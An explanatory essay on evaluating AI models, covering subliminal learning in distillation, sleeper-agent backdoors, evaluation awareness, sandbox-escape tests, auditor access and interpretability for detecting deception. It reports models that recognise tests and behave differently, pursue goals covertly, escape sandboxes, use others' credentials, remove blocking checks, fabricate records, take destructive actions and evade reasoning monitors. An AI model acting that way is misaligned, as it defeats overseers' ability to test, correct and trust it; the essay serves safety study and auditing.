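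Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each training step that would have improved digit classification. Accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, about the level of guessing, but the student matched the three outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the removed part of the gradient had caused the transfer. It also means that two students can start from the same weights and match the same outputs equally closely, yet differ greatly in what else they can do. Starting from the same weights makes it likely, but not certain, that matching outputs will bring the internals closer.

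Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between language models without a shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary, because teacher and student must share the structures that connect a preference to a pattern of numbers. Tang and colleagues gave Pythia models with 160 million weights a preference for an animal and trained students on the numbers these teachers produced. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain among those students.

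| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance, but the effect is far stronger when the teacher and student come from the same model. The frequencies of the numbers may explain part of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students from the same model as the teacher kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect. Sharing a model gave no consistent advantage in another type of distillation, where students learned from the teacher's output probabilities on text the students had written. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that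 two models share internals.

Failed transfer is also hard to interpret, because a weak effect need not mean that teacher and student differ internally. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used teachers and students that came from the same model. They trained the students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition of limited rank. A Qwen student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. Replacing the standard instruction at the start of the prompt cut the rank-32 figure to 19.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia with all the weights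 trained.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* expresses the hope that if a model behaves safely but has hidden unsafe traits, distilling it into fresh weights might copy the safe behaviour without the traits. The argument relies partly on the claim that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, which the Pythia experiments contradict. However, those experiments involved small models and harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours, so they are weak evidence about whether a trait such as deception would pass to a student with fresh weights.

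## When is agreement in behaviour enough?

Whether you need to look inside a model depends on what you want to know about it. If two networks give the same output for every input they will ever receive, anyone who only uses the outputs can replace one with the other and ignore their internal differences.

Testing can sometimes establish that a network behaves correctly on every relevant input. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to add modulo 59, so a user can check them all without needing to know whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. For small networks, formal verification can cover a whole region of inputs. Both methods require knowing in advance which inputs the network will receive.

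Most models accept too many inputs for either method, so their users have to take some risk. A rough estimate of what it costs to rely on matching behaviour is

expected cost = number of queries × disagreement rate × average cost of a disagreement.

If two networks agree on all n independent test inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 3/n of inputs of that kind. That is enough if the networks will be used on similar inputs and mistakes do little harm. If the inputs change, the bound no longer applies. If most of the harm comes from a few rare mistakes, the test may not include any of the inputs that cause them.

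Some questions are about the mechanism itself. Suppose two lending models made the same decision about every past applicant, but one relies on income and the other on postcode, which the law forbids. Their past decisions cannot show which model is legal. An auditor could change an applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes, but such a test is harder if the law forbids using ethnicity and the model infers it from a combination of name, address and job. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its reasoning.

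### Replacing a model with a compressed copy

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort 100,000 customer messages a day into queues, and wants to switch to a 4-bit copy that saves $200 a day. It has the original model and a record of real messages. It should run both models on those messages and compare their answers one by one, because two models can be equally accurate and still sort many messages differently.

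If the copy gives the same answers as the original on 3,000 randomly chosen messages, it will probably send at most 100 messages a day to a different queue. If redirecting each one costs 50 cents, the company loses at most $50 a day and can switch to the copy without examining either model's internals.

If one message in 100,000 reports a gas leak, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97 per cent chance of containing no such message. The company could instead collect 300 gas-leak reports from the past year's records. If the copy handles all 300 as the original does, it probably disagrees with the original on at most 1 per cent of such messages, or about one every 100 days. If that is still too many, the company can have a person handle any message that mentions danger.

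The company would also need to repeat the comparison if it started serving customers in another language. Running the original on a small random share of new messages would help reveal such changes. But even perfect agreement shows only that the copy is as good as the original. If the original has a hidden flaw, a faithful copy may have it too.

### Judging a general-purpose model before release

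A developer about to release a general-purpose model has no trusted original to compare it with. Users will give it tasks that nobody anticipated, some will try to make it misbehave, and a single failure could cause serious harm.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed how a dangerous model can pass ordinary tests. The researchers trained language models to act normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient black-box test will find.

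Later work found that simple classifiers could often detect from a model's activations when a planted trigger was about to make it misbehave. This is good evidence that a model's internals can reveal something that isn't visible in its outputs. But the researchers had planted the triggers themselves, and a harmful tendency that arises by accident in training might not produce such a clear signal.

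### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently under test without anyone planting a trigger, if it can distinguish tests from real use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it classifies a situation as real use, and never when it classifies it as a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If it also mistakes 10 per cent of real situations for tests, the rate in use will be 4.5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would make the developer's estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

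Models often identify tests without mentioning them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. In the example above, discarding the 2.3 per cent of transcripts that mention a test would raise the measured rate only from 1 to 1.02 per cent.

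Newer models show the same ability. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. The percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

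Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, an article in The Decoder, describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo trained models such as o3 and o4-mini not to pursue unintended goals covertly. The rate of covert behaviour fell from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often noted in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that recognising the test helped to lower the rate. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

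Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

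The researchers think a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the test is measuring. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as an attack. The real cases matched the test cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the study suggests that developers cannot correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that models behave worse in real use.

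### Changing what the model believes about the test

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a programming task that tempted models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. peralice calls these results tentative, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

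In a larger experiment, researchers gave ten models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that compliance differed between the two conditions by an average of about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

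With access to the internals, researchers can try to suppress the recognition instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for doing this, applied to six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. Researchers find a direction in activation space that distinguishes test questions from ordinary conversations, then add a multiple of it to the model's activations:

new activation = old activation + α · c,

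where c is the direction, suitably scaled, and α is the strength. A positive α should make the model treat the input more like a test, and a negative α less.

When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being tested in its model Claude Opus 4.7, the model became more deceptive. This is good evidence that some of the model's honesty in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. It is weaker evidence about how often the model deceives real users, because the intervention may put the network into states that it never reaches in normal use.

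The direction may also represent more than recognition of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* contrasts real conversations with questions from honesty and truthfulness tests, and the two sets also differ in topic and format. Subtracting the direction could therefore change how a model answers quiz questions even if its recognition of tests played no part. Adding random directions of the same size would help rule out general damage to the model, but not this explanation.

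Evaluation awareness complicates Anthropic's recent safety results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to isolate the model). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives results from a separate set of audits, in which an investigator with interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internals) reviewed each transcript. The table shows how often a judge concluded that the model's awareness of a test had influenced one of its choices, and how often the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox.

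| Model | Awareness shaped a choice | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often than Mythos 5.1, but it was also more aware of being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. Opus 5.5 did almost as well with hardly more awareness than Mythos 5.1, which suggests that awareness doesn't explain all of it. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes behaviour. Without this, readers cannot tell whether the sandbox results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

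### How much access do auditors need?

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor query a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including all weights and activations, and lets them retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development, such as training data and the results of internal tests.

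They argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit because a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about other inputs without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they can miss hidden triggers. White-box access makes the search more efficient, because gradients show which changes to an input would bring the model closer to failing. Auditors can also alter activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger through the input, or use fine-tuning to look for hidden skills. (Adding noise to the weights, as in the tests for sandbagging, also requires this kind of access.)

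Casper and colleagues also suggest that a model's internals could provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user had mentioned being liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for adapting. But a capable model probably retains what the user said, since it may be useful later in the conversation. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses the information to flatter the user.

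*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it works for any type of model, carries less risk than stronger forms of access and provides evidence about the system itself. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The measurements of evaluation awareness are strong evidence against that claim, at least for models that can recognise the audit. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so its main conclusion is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

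Developers often object that auditors with access to internals could leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks, but auditors would still depend on the developer for access.

### Can interpretability detect deception?

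In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence when the aim is to detect deceit. He compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for something like a brain scan of a model's internals that would reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. In 2025, he said that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

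As evidence of progress, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that they were necessary. He also reports that researchers had found over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's features.

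In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable but argues that interpretability has equally serious problems. Models represent many concepts in overlapping sets of units, and the tools for separating them make errors. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, expects neither approach to make superintelligent systems highly reliable without a breakthrough. He still values interpretability as one layer of defence, because it may catch problems that tests miss.

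The benefit of adding a check of a model's internals to behavioural tests depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose the behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of deceptive models and the internal check misses 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, 3 per cent of deceptive models pass both. If every deceptive model that passes the tests also passes the internal check, 10 per cent pass both, and the second check adds nothing. Nobody can measure this overlap directly for real deceptive models, because a developer doesn't know which of the models that passed both checks are deceptive.

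*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also suggests ways to strengthen black-box methods. Testers could edit a model's written reasoning to include the conclusion that it is not being tested, or question several copies that cannot coordinate and check their answers for inconsistencies. These methods take less effort than reverse-engineering a model, but may become less effective as models learn to recognise them.

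In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given later that year, Nanda describes how his team moved from trying to understand models completely to using methods they can test on current safety problems. He cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. An auditor can therefore learn something useful from internals without knowing the whole mechanism.

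Current methods do not justify relying on interpretability alone. Lee and colleagues, who support its use in evaluation, examined four common families of methods and found none that was falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Establishing even a narrow claim about one circuit can take thousands of interventions. Nanda's position fits this evidence better than the hope for a single reliable scan, though better tools could change that.

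### What developers and evaluators rely on

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditing agents that search for failures. Fixed tests make models easier to compare, but are vulnerable to models that reason about how they are being graded. According to Infobae, the auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Monitoring covers real use, so it can find problems the tests didn't anticipate, but perhaps too late to prevent harm.

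Monitoring also depends partly on models writing down their reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the company monitors all external uses in which Astra operates tools. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising that it is being tested and is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model (its system card), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitoring a model's actions doesn't require readable reasoning, but it may not reveal a plan before the model carries it out.

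Anthropic also relies mainly on behaviour. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also cited external testing by METR, which evaluates AI models, to support its assessment that the risk from automated AI research is low. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

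Interpretability can add information even when the behaviour is known. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic says its analyses of the model's internals indicate that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough to prevent them.

An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. Many of the models used as evaluators come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique says this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

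In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will analyse model internals. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether the models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

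These assessors will have access to training data, saved copies of models and monitoring records, which is much more than black-box access. thezvi argues that this access still falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but outsiders may be unable to check them.
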